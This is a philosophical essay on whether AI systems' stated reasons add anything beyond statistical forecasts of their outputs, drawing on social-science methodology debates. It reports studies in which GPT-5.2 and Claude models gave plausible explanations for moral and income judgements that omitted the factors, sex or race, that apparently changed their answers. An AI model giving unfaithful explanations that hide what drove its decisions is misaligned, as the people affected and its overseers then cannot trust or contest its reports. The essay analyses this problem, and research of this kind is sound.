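# Whether an AI system's stated reasons amount to more than predictions of its behaviour

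## What is claimed when stated reasons are said to reduce to predictions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons for their answers. When asked whether a patient has heart disease, such a system will return a verdict and a paragraph defending it. A stated reason is text that a system puts forward as its reason for an answer or an action. One view holds that this text tells us only what the system is likely to output next, so anyone with a good enough statistical model of those outputs could ignore it. This view rests on the reduction claim, which is that a statistical model of the system's outputs already contains everything that a stated reason tells us. The opposing view, which has a long history in the philosophy of social science, holds that reasons explain, mean and justify in ways that no forecast can.

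In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a self-driving car. If the car continues ahead, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that swerving would require an "active evasive maneuver" that creates a new hazard for people outside the car, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and defended the first by citing a "principle of not taking active measures" to harm others.

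GPT-5.2's explanation doesn't mention sex, and every consideration in it applies equally to both questions. Yet the women live in both answers. The model may have been sparing women all along, and the evasive manoeuvres it cited may have played no part in its choice. This pair of answers cannot establish that, because the researchers collected only one output per question. A model that chose at random with equal odds would stay on the first question and swerve on the second one time in four. On another dilemma from the same set, GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary.

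### What kind of text a stated reason is

Whether a stated reason can affect a model's answer depends on when the model writes it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds the growing text back into itself at every step (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is therefore part of the input that produces the answer and can affect it. A post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after the answer, cannot have affected it, though the answer may have affected the explanation. The order of writing shows only that a chain of thought can affect the answer, since a model may write a long one and still draw its answer from something else.

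In the driving case, the researchers varied at random whether a model had to answer first or explain first, but GPT-5.2 also works through a separate reasoning trace before it writes its visible reply. An explanation that appears before the answer may therefore still come after the model has in effect settled on that answer. The trace and the explanation are also not interchangeable. In the Qwen 3 models, from which the researchers could extract whole traces, the traces averaged 722 words and the explanations meant for users averaged 135.

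Asking a model to explain its answer may also change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for the public in a housing experiment, therefore warns against treating explanations as passive readouts. GPT-5.2, for example, might have chosen differently if it had not also been asked for a reason.

The word "reason" also has several senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it, and a motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and that may be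 their motivating reason. The entry also distinguishes explanatory reasons, which can explain an action without having motivated the agent. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, but she was never unfaithful, and his belief that she was explains the killing.

We can ask three questions about the hazard that GPT-5.2 cited: whether it favours staying on course, whether GPT-5.2 stayed on course for that reason, and which facts about the model or its input explain the output. The facts that explain the output might be ones that nobody would offer as a reason. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can act for reasons at all, but we can ask the third question without settling that dispute.

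A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a reason can have either property without the other. An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer, and a convincing explanation can hide the factors that produced the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports an example in which models had to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. When the prompt used a rationale to guide the models, their edits were smaller and closer to what humans would pick out, but less faithful, because they were less successful at changing the models' own decisions.

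GPT-5.2's explanation is plausible because it reads like sound safety engineering, but Mayne and colleagues class it as unfaithful. They count an explanation as faithful when reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. This is a sensible test, but using it as a definition would settle a good part of the dispute in advance, since faithful reasons would then be predictive by stipulation. It is safer to keep "faithful" for the relation between the reason and whatever produced the answer, and to treat successful prediction as evidence of that relation.

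### What the forecaster has to work with

A statistical model of outputs is any model that forecasts what a system will output from its inputs and past outputs, without regard to what the outputs mean or justify. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, built such models for the same kind of dilemma. Takemoto gave each of 75 language model configurations up to 10,000 crash scenarios that varied in nine factors, and estimated how much a change in each factor shifts the probability of a choice on average. This yields nine numbers per configuration, which can be obtained without reading any explanations. In this method, as *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, a positive number for gender means that the language model tends to spare females, and a positive number for intervention means that it tends towards inaction.

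Numbers like these could explain GPT-5.2's switch. As a simplification, suppose that a model's leaning towards staying on course is a sum of weights. Let *g* be the weight it gives to sparing women, and let *k* be the combined weight of everything the two questions share, such as a preference for inaction and a penalty for people who cross on red. In the first question, staying on course spares the women, so the leaning is *k* + *g*. In the second, it kills them, so the leaning is *k* − *g*. The model will stay in the first and swerve in the second whenever *g* is greater than the absolute value of *k*. A forecaster who knew that GPT-5.2's weights met this condition would have predicted both answers, and would have predicted better without reading the model's explanation.

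This forecaster is an observer outside the system. The reduction claim is about what that observer learns from the system's stated reasons, and someone could make the same claim about a human civil servant. It differs from the more familiar claim that language models only predict text, which is about how the system works. Millière and Buckner call the usual argument for that claim the redescription fallacy. They say it ignores the later training that fits a model for other purposes, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

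Everything that follows depends on one further distinction. A stated reason is itself an output. Write *r* for the stated reason, *x* for a new question, *y* for the system's answer to it, and *H* for the record that the forecaster already holds. To claim that the reason adds nothing to the forecast is to claim that

P(*y* | *x*, *H*, *r*) = P(*y* | *x*, *H*).

The strength of this claim depends on what *H* includes. If *H* includes only the system's other behaviour, meaning its answers and actions without explanations, the claim is strong, because it implies that stated reasons are redundant and the forecaster could delete them unread. If *H* includes every text the system has produced, including *r*, the equation is true whatever *r* is. The claim is then only that stated reasons are more data for the forecaster, and they could still be the most informative data available. An argument for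 this modest claim is easily mistaken for an argument for the strong one.

### Four readings of the claim

"Everything that a stated reason tells us" is still vague, because we can learn different kinds of things from a reason. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that, for models that account for human choices, predicting a choice, supplying a plausible rationale for it and explaining it are separate achievements, and that evidence for one does not establish the next. The reduction claim likewise has predictive, explanatory, interpretive and normative readings, and one can consistently accept some of them and reject others.

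On the predictive reading, the claim is the equation above, with *H* limited to other behaviour. In the driving dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues had five other language models guess what GPT-5.2 would do once the sexes were swapped, and all five guessed wrong after seeing the explanation. Explanations could still help in most cases. Evidence that forecasts improve on average, over many questions, when the forecaster sees the reasons would weaken the predictive reading. How much it would do so again depends on *H*. The predictors in that experiment had only one earlier answer to go on, and an improvement over such a short record leaves open whether reasons would still help someone who had ten thousand earlier answers.

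On the explanatory reading, a forecaster who gets every answer right knows why GPT-5.2 swerved, or at least no stated reason could add to what she knows. This reading would be much stronger if two models made the same predictions if and only if they used the same reasoning process, an assumption that Herrewijnen and colleagues take from earlier work on explanation methods. They doubt that the assumption works for language models, because the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. An old philosophical counterexample is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database. Its outputs could match a thinker's, but the explanation for them would be quite different.

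Evidence against the explanatory reading would come from experiments on the process that produces a model's answer. If interfering with the consideration a model cites changes its answer, and the record of outputs did not already reveal that dependence, then the stated reason gave information about causes that the forecaster lacked. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) distinguishes two things a model might learn to describe, its own pattern of outputs and its internal mechanisms. A true report of the mechanisms is the kind that would count against the reading, but an unfaithful reason would not. If the hazard of swerving played no part in GPT-5.2's choice, for example, then citing it gives no information about the cause that a statistical model could lack.

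GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current trajectory is "generally preferred". This could mean that a car should never swerve into people, or that it should avoid swerving unless something outweighs the risk. If it means the second, the later answer breaks no rule, but it is unclear what outweighed the risk, since only the sexes had changed. On the interpretive reading, such questions are about outputs. The meaning of the sentence is the pattern of answers that goes with it, and anyone who can forecast the pattern knows the meaning. An argument against this reading would have to show that an interpreter must settle what the sentence means before deriving any forecast from it. The experiment offers some support for that argument, because the instructions told the predictors to forecast by "simulating their moral reasoning", which means following the explanation as an explanation. A defender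 of the reading can reply that the predictors were also language models and used only statistics to get from text to forecast. Accuracy scores will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same scores.

The normative reading makes the strongest claim, that even what a reason justifies reduces to facts about what the system will output. Whether the hazard to pedestrians is a good enough reason to let four passengers die seems to be a different question from whether GPT-5.2 will cite that hazard again. One can argue against this reading by showing that someone could forecast a reason perfectly and still find it a bad reason. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) treats a model's explanation as a justification at the level of content, consisting of reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, and not as a trace of its activations. On this view, the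 problem with GPT-5.2's two answers is that its case for the first is equally a case against the second. Someone who accepted the reason as a justification will find fault with GPT-5.2, whereas a forecaster who expected it to stay on course will correct the forecast.

A defender of the normative reading has to explain away that difference. One way is to equate a good justification with one that people accept, which can be studied with data. Takemoto, for example, scores models by their distance from preferences estimated from 40 million human decisions. But this replaces a model of the system's outputs with a model of people's decisions, and the reduction claim was about the system.

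### Who needs the answer

Herrewijnen and colleagues say that developers, regulators and affected users would use a system's explanations to understand and contest its decisions. These groups need different things from a stated reason.

An auditor checking whether a system treats men and women alike is concerned with thousands of decisions, and can learn a lot from a method like Takemoto's without any explanations from the system. Stated reasons matter to the auditor when they suggest something to test, or when the operator has promised that the system follows the policy it cites.

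A person affected by a decision has only that decision to go on, and usually cannot run the system again. In another example from Mayne and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman earned more than $50,000 a year, named her executive job as the dominant factor, and mentioned neither race nor marital status. When the researchers changed her from White to Black and from never married to divorced, the prediction reversed. The example does not show which change caused the reversal. If a lender refused the woman in the altered profile a loan because of such a prediction, she would want to know whether her race had counted against her and whether anything in the explanation justified the refusal. Knowing that explanations improve forecasts on average would not help her.

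An engineer wants to change the behaviour, and so cares most about its causes. If GPT-5.2 swerved because of who was in the car, new instructions about evasive manoeuvres will not fix the fault. The engineer may be content with a stated reason that is a terrible justification for the swerve, as long as it accurately reports the cause, because it then shows what to repair.

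## The dispute in social science between understanding reasons and predicting behaviour

For much of the twentieth century, historians and sociologists argued about whether people's reasons for acting add anything to a good record of what they do. One camp defended interpretive understanding, often called *Verstehen*, which means understanding an action through what it meant to the agent and why it seemed worth doing. The other camp wanted regularities that anyone could check. In *Reasons, Causes, and Empathetic Understanding*, Derden (1978) reviewed the first camp's main theses, such as the claim that we can explain what someone does for a reason without generalisations. Derden found it amazing that philosophers had seriously maintained the opposite of every one of these theses.

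### Weber's double demand

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Definition of Sociology*, wanted both to understand people's reasons and to predict their behaviour. He called an account of an action adequate in meaning if its parts fit together in a way that we, by our ordinary habits of thought, recognise as typical. He called it causally adequate if experience shows that events of this kind will probably happen this way. In his example, the correct solution to a sum is adequate in meaning because anyone who can calculate can follow it. A causally adequate account of the same sum gives the probability that people will get it right or wrong, so it has to include the mistakes they typically make.

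Weber thought that social science needs both to understand people's reasons and to test that understanding against what happens. A regularity in behaviour stays incomprehensible, however exactly we measure it, if we can't connect it with any meaning, and an interpretation is only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone compares it with events. People's conscious motives may hide the real ones even from themselves, so even an honest self-report has limited value. Actions that look alike may come from opposite motives. A person may also feel several conflicting impulses, all of them intelligible, and then only the outcome shows which was strongest.

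Weber's example of an interpretation confirmed by observed behaviour was Gresham's Law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, it makes sense to spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. People had noticed the better coins disappearing before anyone formulated the law, but Weber says they lacked a causal understanding of it until then. The reasoning about silver would also be worthless as an account of real behaviour if the figures did not show the coins disappearing. He contrasts this with the historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia shaped the character of Western civilisation. That theory can be checked only against how the Persians behaved in places where they won, such as Egypt and Jerusalem, so it has to remain a hypothesis.

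By these standards, GPT-5.2's defence of staying on course in the driving dilemma is adequate in meaning, but the model swerved in the swapped version, which casts doubt on whether the defence is causally adequate. Takemoto's statistical estimates are nearly the opposite case. They describe regularities, but labelling them with terms such as "gender" and "intervention" already involves some interpretation.

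### Whether understanding can verify anything

The American sociologist Theodore Abel accepted Weber's demand for statistics and asked what understanding could add. In *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948), he describes watching a neighbour on a freezing day get up from his desk, chop some wood, light a fire and go back to writing. The observer understands this by translating the temperature into a feeling of cold and the fire into a feeling of warmth, then linking the two with a maxim from his own experience, that people who feel cold look for warmth. In Abel's view, this shows only that the connection is possible, since the neighbour might have lit the fire because he was expecting a guest.

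Abel's second case is a statistical finding that fewer couples in a farming community marry after bad harvests. We understand this immediately by applying the maxim that people who feel insecure avoid new commitments. But if the figures had gone the other way, we could have understood that too, since hardship is a reason to share a household. We could not have used the maxim to predict which way the figures would go. Abel concluded that interpretive understanding relieves our puzzlement and suggests hypotheses, but does not verify them.

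The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* attributes a similar view to Carl Hempel and sets out a reply by Karsten Stueber. Stueber argues that a belief explains an action as the agent's reason only given the agent's other relevant beliefs and desires. Nobody has a general procedure for working out which of a person's thoughts are relevant in a particular situation, so we have to re-enact the person's thinking in our own minds. On this view, empathy helps to justify an explanation as well as to suggest it. Stueber concedes that the explanation also relies on empirical generalisations. His argument also depends on our having no other way to pick out the relevant thoughts, and that could change.

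In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch objected to Weber's idea that statistics could check an interpretation. He argued that someone who mistakes a tribe's magical rites for a failed attempt at technology needs a better interpretation, because figures on when the tribe performs the rites will not correct the mistake. Similarly, someone could know how likely each word of Chinese is to occur without understanding Chinese or even realising that it was a language.

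Winch, who drew on Wittgenstein, thought that to act meaningfully is to follow a rule, and that a rule exists only where someone could make a mistake. For example, a forecaster who knew no arithmetic might predict every answer that a class of children would give to Weber's sum, but he would not know which answers were wrong.

I think this is a strong argument against equating meaning with word frequencies, but the reduction claim allows the forecaster much more than word frequencies. His record could include what people do after they hear a sentence, and whom they correct and when. Figures can also count against an interpretation, as Winch accepted. If the tribe gave up its rites as soon as it had irrigation, the technological reading would look better. Alasdair MacIntyre raised a different problem in 1967. Since people don't act on every reason they have, finding out which one was at work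 is partly a causal inquiry. (Donald Davidson had already argued, in 1963, that reasons are causes.)

### Whether "the thing to do" explains what someone did

Hempel gave the opposing camp its most exact theory. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he describes an explanation as an argument that shows why we should have expected the event. He takes an example from John Dewey, who, while washing up, moved some glasses from hot suds to a plate, upside down, and saw bubbles swell out from under the rims and then shrink back. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as everything cooled. Given those facts and the gas laws, the bubbles had to behave as they did. Hempel's account is called the covering-law model because a general law covers the particular case. Anyone who had constructed the argument beforehand could have used it to predict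 the bubbles.

Hempel did not think that every reliable generalisation explains, so his theory differs from the explanatory reading of the reduction claim, on which a perfect forecaster already knows why. Suppose that all the members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. From this you can predict that Harry Smith, a member, will be bald, but you can't explain why he is. Nor can you conclude that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. A law, unlike this coincidence, supports conclusions about what would happen if things were different. A statistical model could be right about how an AI system answers every question anyone has put to it and still fail to support such conclusions, so even Hempel's theory doesn't let us infer an explanation from accurate forecasts alone.

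The philosopher William Dray attacked the covering-law model in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021), a critical essay on the book, discusses his example of Louis XIV, who died unpopular because his policies damaged French interests. If we look for the law behind this explanation, we might first suggest that rulers who harm their subjects' interests become unpopular. This is too loose, so we restrict it to rulers who also fight foreign wars, persecute religious minorities and keep a parasitic court. Eventually the law covers hardly anyone but Louis, and our only reason to believe it is that we already accept the explanation. The essay compares this to timing a rock's fall from a tower and then announcing, as a law, that the same rock will always take that long to fall from that tower.

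Dray also pointed out that being told "That's what always happens" doesn't usually help us understand something that puzzles us. The essay replies, fairly, that Hempel never claimed otherwise, since in his model the laws and the initial conditions together explain the event. But Dray's remark counts against some versions of the reduction claim. If a lender's system refused a woman a loan, and an expert told her only that it always refuses applicants with her profile, she could reasonably say she had received no explanation.

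Dray's own proposal was rational explanation. The historian reconstructs how the agent reasoned from an end to a means, given the circumstances as the agent saw them, and tries to show that the action was "the thing to have done for the reasons given". Even if the agent's beliefs were false, the historian must judge whether the action would have been appropriate had they been true, so the explanation always contains an appraisal.

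Hempel replies in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that an acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must give us good grounds for believing that it did happen. Suppose we learn that an agent was in a certain situation, and that the appropriate thing to do in that situation was *x*. We then have grounds for believing that *x* would have been rational, but not that the agent did *x*, because people often fail to do what is rational. We also need the premise that the agent was rational and so disposed to do what the situation called for. Adding it turns Dray's principle about what one should do into a generalisation about what rational agents do, which is the kind of law Dray wanted to avoid. Hempel says more briefly in *Dispositional Explanation and the Covering-Law Model* (1976) that a norm cannot explain why the agent in fact did *x*.

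*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* mentions a standard medical counterexample to Hempel's opening condition. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, a form of paralysis, although not everyone with syphilis gets it. If most don't, we can explain a case that we had no good grounds to expect. *Explaining the Explainers* raises the related difficulty that people can revise or reject the policies they have been trying to follow. Thomas Becket changed his way of life completely when he became archbishop, and it is hard to see which regularity about rational agents would have covered that change.

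Hempel saw a more worrying problem. If Henry believes that the streets are slushy, we expect him to put on galoshes only if he also wants to keep his feet dry. We normally infer people's beliefs and goals from what they do by assuming that they act sensibly. If Henry then goes out in his slippers, we can always keep that assumption by changing our minds about what he believes or wants. The premise that he is rational would then be true by convention, and not the empirical claim that Hempel needed. Hempel answered that we do sometimes give the premise up. When a man overlooks something he clearly knows, we may say that he acted irrationally without changing our view of his beliefs or goals. This seems right, but it requires evidence of what a person believes and wants that doesn't come from the action we are explaining.

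I think Hempel has the better argument about why an action happened, because showing that it was reasonable doesn't show that the agent did it for that reason, or did it at all. But this doesn't support the normative reading of the reduction claim, since Hempel treated the appraisal of reasonableness as irrelevant to the explanation and never argued that it was really a forecast. James J. Leach proposed a compromise in which value judgements of the kind Dray emphasised don't give an explanation its force, but do matter when we decide whether its hypotheses are acceptable.

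### Facts that need interpreting before anyone can count them

So far, both camps have assumed that we know what the agent did and are looking for the reason. Charles Taylor questioned this in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). A raised hand is a vote only where people share an understanding of what a motion, a majority and an abstention are. Taylor argued that a political scientist who counts the hands and surveys the voters about what they were thinking still doesn't capture the shared practice that makes the gesture a vote. He contrasted societies where independent parties bargain with traditional Japanese villages that decided by consensus. Two people in such a village might make the same movements as two bargainers without negotiating, because the practice of negotiation didn't exist there.

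Taylor also argued that we can't predict human history exactly, because people come to describe themselves in new ways and then act on those descriptions. To predict what they will do, we would need concepts that they haven't invented yet.

Thomas Kuhn replied in 1991 that the natural sciences also depend on concepts that people learn from a community. The Greeks, unlike us, counted the sun and the moon among the planets. If astronomers rely on interpretation and still predict eclipses, then the need for interpretation doesn't rule out prediction. Taylor's argument still supports a more modest claim, that someone has to decide what counts as an answer *y* before anyone can estimate its probability. With GPT-5.2 this was easy, because the car could only stay on course or swerve. It would be harder to forecast whether a system will "apologise" or "refuse", because two forecasters could agree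 about every word of its reply and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

### Prediction as the test of a theory

The economist Milton Friedman went further than Abel or Hempel. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, and that its assumptions need not be realistic. We can predict where the leaves on a tree will be densest by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he does the relevant mathematics, although he doesn't. Friedman thought that the reasons businessmen stated in questionnaires about their motives might suggest why a prediction had failed, but were almost useless for testing a theory.

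Daniel Hausman's 1992 reply compares a theory to a used car. Even a buyer who only wants the car to run well has reason to look under the bonnet, because a road test covers only some roads, and the buyer wants to know how the car will run on others and what to do if it breaks down. Similarly, if a theory's past predictions are a limited sample and conditions may change, the truth of its assumptions matters even to someone who cares only about prediction.

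Statisticians had a similar dispute. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman distinguished statisticians who assume a model of how nature produced the data and estimate its parameters from those who treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new data well. He thought his colleagues relied far too heavily on the first approach. But he also described a problem with using the best predictor as an explanation. There are 142,506 ways to choose five predictors from thirty variables. Many of these sets may fit almost equally well, yet each implies that different variables matter. David Cox objected in a published comment that we often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in which the data arose.

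Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) goes a step further and shows that a false model can predict better than the true one. Suppose that an outcome depends on two causes,

*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + noise,

and that the noise has variance σ². An analyst who knows that both causes matter still has to estimate both coefficients from *n* cases, and each estimate adds some error. If she leaves out *x*₂, her model is false, but she has one fewer coefficient to estimate. For new outcomes at the same values of *x*₁ and *x*₂, the false model has the smaller expected squared error whenever

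*n* · *s*² · (1 − ρ²) · β₂² < σ².

Here *s*² is the variance of *x*₂ in the sample and ρ is its correlation with *x*₁, with both variables measured from their means. If β₂ is 0.5, *s*² is 1, ρ is 0.9 and σ² is 4, the false model predicts better, on average, in samples of up to 84 cases, and the true model predicts better in larger samples.

A stated reason could be like *x*₂. It might correctly report a factor that affects the system's answers and still not improve the forecasts of someone with a short record, because the factor has a small effect or overlaps with something the forecaster already uses. A failure to improve forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a reason is unfaithful. A false reason could also improve forecasts if it happened to correlate with the real cause.

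Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues tried to bring the two aims together in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They distinguish studies by whether they focus on particular effects or on outcomes, and by whether their conclusions concern the world as it is or the world after something has changed. They recommend more work that predicts outcomes under changed conditions. This standard would rule out Hempel's generalisation that every member of a school board is bald, which fails if someone with hair joins. A causal story would also have to predict such outcomes as well as sound convincing.

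### Predicting children's grades, and asking what the models missed

A very large test of social prediction shows what is at stake. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. By the time of the test, researchers had published more than 750 articles from these data. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited other researchers to predict six outcomes when the children were fifteen, including their school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The 160 teams that submitted valid predictions had 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. They also saw the outcomes at fifteen for half of the families. The organisers kept back the other half and used part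 of it for the final scores.

The score was one minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the training average for everyone. A perfect model would get 1, and guessing the average would get 0. The best models got about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. For every outcome, even the two submissions that differed most had predictions closer to each other than the best submission's predictions were to the truth.

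Salganik and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because social scientists believed they had learned a great deal from the same data. They suggest three ways to resolve it. We could measure understanding by prediction, as Friedman would, and conclude that we understand very little about how children's lives unfold. We could say that understanding comes from description or causal inference, so poor forecasts don't show that we lack it. Or we could conclude that our current understanding is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't include a theory of why lives are hard to predict.

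Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and carried out 114 interviews. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted accurately. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

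Bella's childhood had been happy, but after the models' last data were collected, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. During the term those grades covered, he had been attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. At nine, Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In the interview, she described physical fights and times when her mother threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

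Lundberg and colleagues divide the error of any such forecast into two parts. Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data still have different outcomes, and no model that uses only those data can remove it. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for such people. Studying more people would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each person more questions would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error, because the model would have more combinations of answers to learn about. The interviews did not turn up any short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

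The interviews show that a person's account can contain information that even a very long record lacks, but I don't think they show that understanding beats prediction. The families knew how things had turned out when they told their stories, while the models had no information about events after the age of nine. A fair comparison would ask an interviewer and a model to make forecasts about the same nine-year-olds. The stories are also what Weber called plausible hypotheses. Other children lose a parent and do well at school, and the researchers say only that such events may explain the surprising grades. A defender of the reduction claim could even cite Hennessey's case, because a survey with a better question about her mother might have picked up part of what the interviewer learned. The interviews don't settle whether everything in a person's account could be added to the record.

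### Which arguments need a human agent

Some of these arguments assume that the agent is a person or something very like one. Weber's interpretive understanding aims at an action's meaning for the agent, and he thought we can understand a machine only through the purposes of the people who make and use it. He was unsure how far we can understand even animals, since we cannot reliably establish their states of mind. Abel's observer needs to have been cold himself, and Stueber's has to re-enact the agent's thoughts. According to the *Empathy* entry, re-enactment gets harder as the other person's commitments differ more from our own, and we sometimes have to fall back on a detached, theoretical explanation. With an AI system, we may have to start with that kind of explanation. Taylor's argument from self-description applies only to agents whose new ideas about themselves change how they act,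 and whether any AI system is like that is an empirical question.

Winch's point about Chinese applies to AI systems because it concerns the observer. Someone who could predict every word a system writes, but didn't recognise them as words, would not know what they meant, whether or not the system understands anything. Dray's appraisal applies too. We can ask whether the hazard to pedestrians was a good reason to stay on course without deciding whether GPT-5.2 has beliefs or ends, but we claim more if we call it GPT-5.2's reason.

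The arguments about prediction don't depend on what kind of thing produces the data, so Hausman's used car and Shmueli's inequality also apply to AI systems. The low scores in the Fragile Families study don't transfer as easily. Lundberg and colleagues expect that forecasts over very short periods may be an exception, and a language model answers within seconds or minutes, which leaves little time for unforeseen events, such as the death of a child's father, to change the outcome. We can also ask a model exactly the same question many times, which we can't do with a child. If the model's settings stay fixed, the spread of its answers gives a direct estimate of the irreducible error.

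Hempel's demand is harder to meet for an AI system than for a person. When a neighbour tells us that he lit a fire because he was cold, we assume he is the sort of agent who acts on such reasons, and we are usually right. We can't assume this of a language model, which can produce a good reason for almost anything. Before we could cite the hazard of swerving to explain why GPT-5.2 stayed on course, we would need evidence that it generally stays on course when swerving would create that hazard, and its answer to the swapped question counts against this.

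## Working out what a system's stated reason means

To check whether a system generally acts on a reason, we have to know which answers the reason implies. Suppose a university lets a language model decide on students' requests for more time on an essay. The model turns down Ana's request and writes, "The request came after the deadline, and granting it would be unfair to students who submitted on time." To test this reason, we have to decide which answers it commits the system to giving other students.

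### From a reason to a principle

The refusal includes both lateness and unfairness, but not how they fit together. The system could be following any of at least three principles. It might never grant a late request. It might refuse any extension that gives one student an advantage over the rest, whether or not the request is late. Or it might refuse late requests unless the student has a good excuse.

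Two similar cases help separate these. Ben also asked late, but he had been in hospital all week, so extra time would only replace the time he lost. Chloe asked before the deadline and just wants more time to polish her essay.

| Principle | Ben's extension | Chloe's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Never grant a late request | forbids | permits |
| Never give one student an advantage | permits | forbids |
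| Refuse late requests unless there is a good excuse | permits | permits |

"Permits" here means only that the principle gives no ground for refusing. If the system gives Ben his extension, it isn't following the "never late" principle, and if it gives Chloe hers, it isn't following the "no advantage" principle. If it refuses them both, all three principles remain possible, because the system may have had another reason to refuse, although refusing Ben makes the "never late" principle more likely. So the most useful cases are the ones that a principle forbids.

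One way to find candidate principles is to reconstruct ordinary arguments in formal logic, as *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) does. The paper assumes that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so it discards any reconstruction in which the conclusion doesn't follow. It also tries to avoid inconsistent or circular reconstructions. Assuming validity is a good way to propose principles but a bad way to judge them, since it would turn every stated reason into a valid argument.

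The next step is to compare the principle with the system's other statements. An explanation may be inconsistent with a model's other outputs, have no rational connection to them, or need too many separate principles. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, calls these failures of systematicity, and argues that systematicity matters more to a model's users than an account of how it reached its output. For example, the system might tell Ana that lateness is decisive, Ben that only the quality of his draft matters, and Chloe that the department has too few markers. Each reason might be respectable, but the three students could not use these reasons to work out how the system would treat a fourth student.

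A system's other statements also help us work out what its stated reason means. Queloz adapts the philosopher Andy Clark's example of a robot that says "The cat is on the mat" whenever it faces a cat on a mat, and can say nothing else. It's doubtful that the robot is thinking about cats. Some philosophers, known as semantic holists, conclude that you have a concept only if you grasp some of what follows from it. Jerry Fodor denied this, but an interpreter has a practical reason to side with the holists. If a system calls requests "unfair" but never draws any other conclusion from unfairness, we have little evidence of what it means by the word.

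Even one answer can contain enough commitments to check against each other. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated the short reply as a policy text. He drew on Robert Brandom's view that anyone who gives a reason takes on commitments, and can lose the right to them if they are incompatible.

### Working out belief and meaning together

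Suppose Ana shows that she sent her request at 11.40 p.m. and the essay was due at midnight. The system may have got the time wrong, or it may mean something else by "the deadline", such as a rule that requests must arrive a day before the essay is due. We need to know what the system means to tell what it takes to be true, and the reverse also holds.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of interpretation around this problem. He imagined a radical interpreter, who at first knows nothing about what a speaker means or believes. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that the interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. If a speaker accepts "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word may have something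 to do with rabbits, but only if he believes that a rabbit is there.

Davidson's solution was to hold belief fixed and solve for meaning. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly believes what she would believe in his place and reasons roughly as she does. These assumptions let her match his simplest sentences to the circumstances in which he says them, then work from those to sentences about things neither of them can see. At some point he will seem irrational however she interprets his words, and then she attributes a mistake to him. Davidson thought charity was necessary for interpretation, because without extensive background agreement we couldn't identify anyone's beliefs, including the ones we disagree with.

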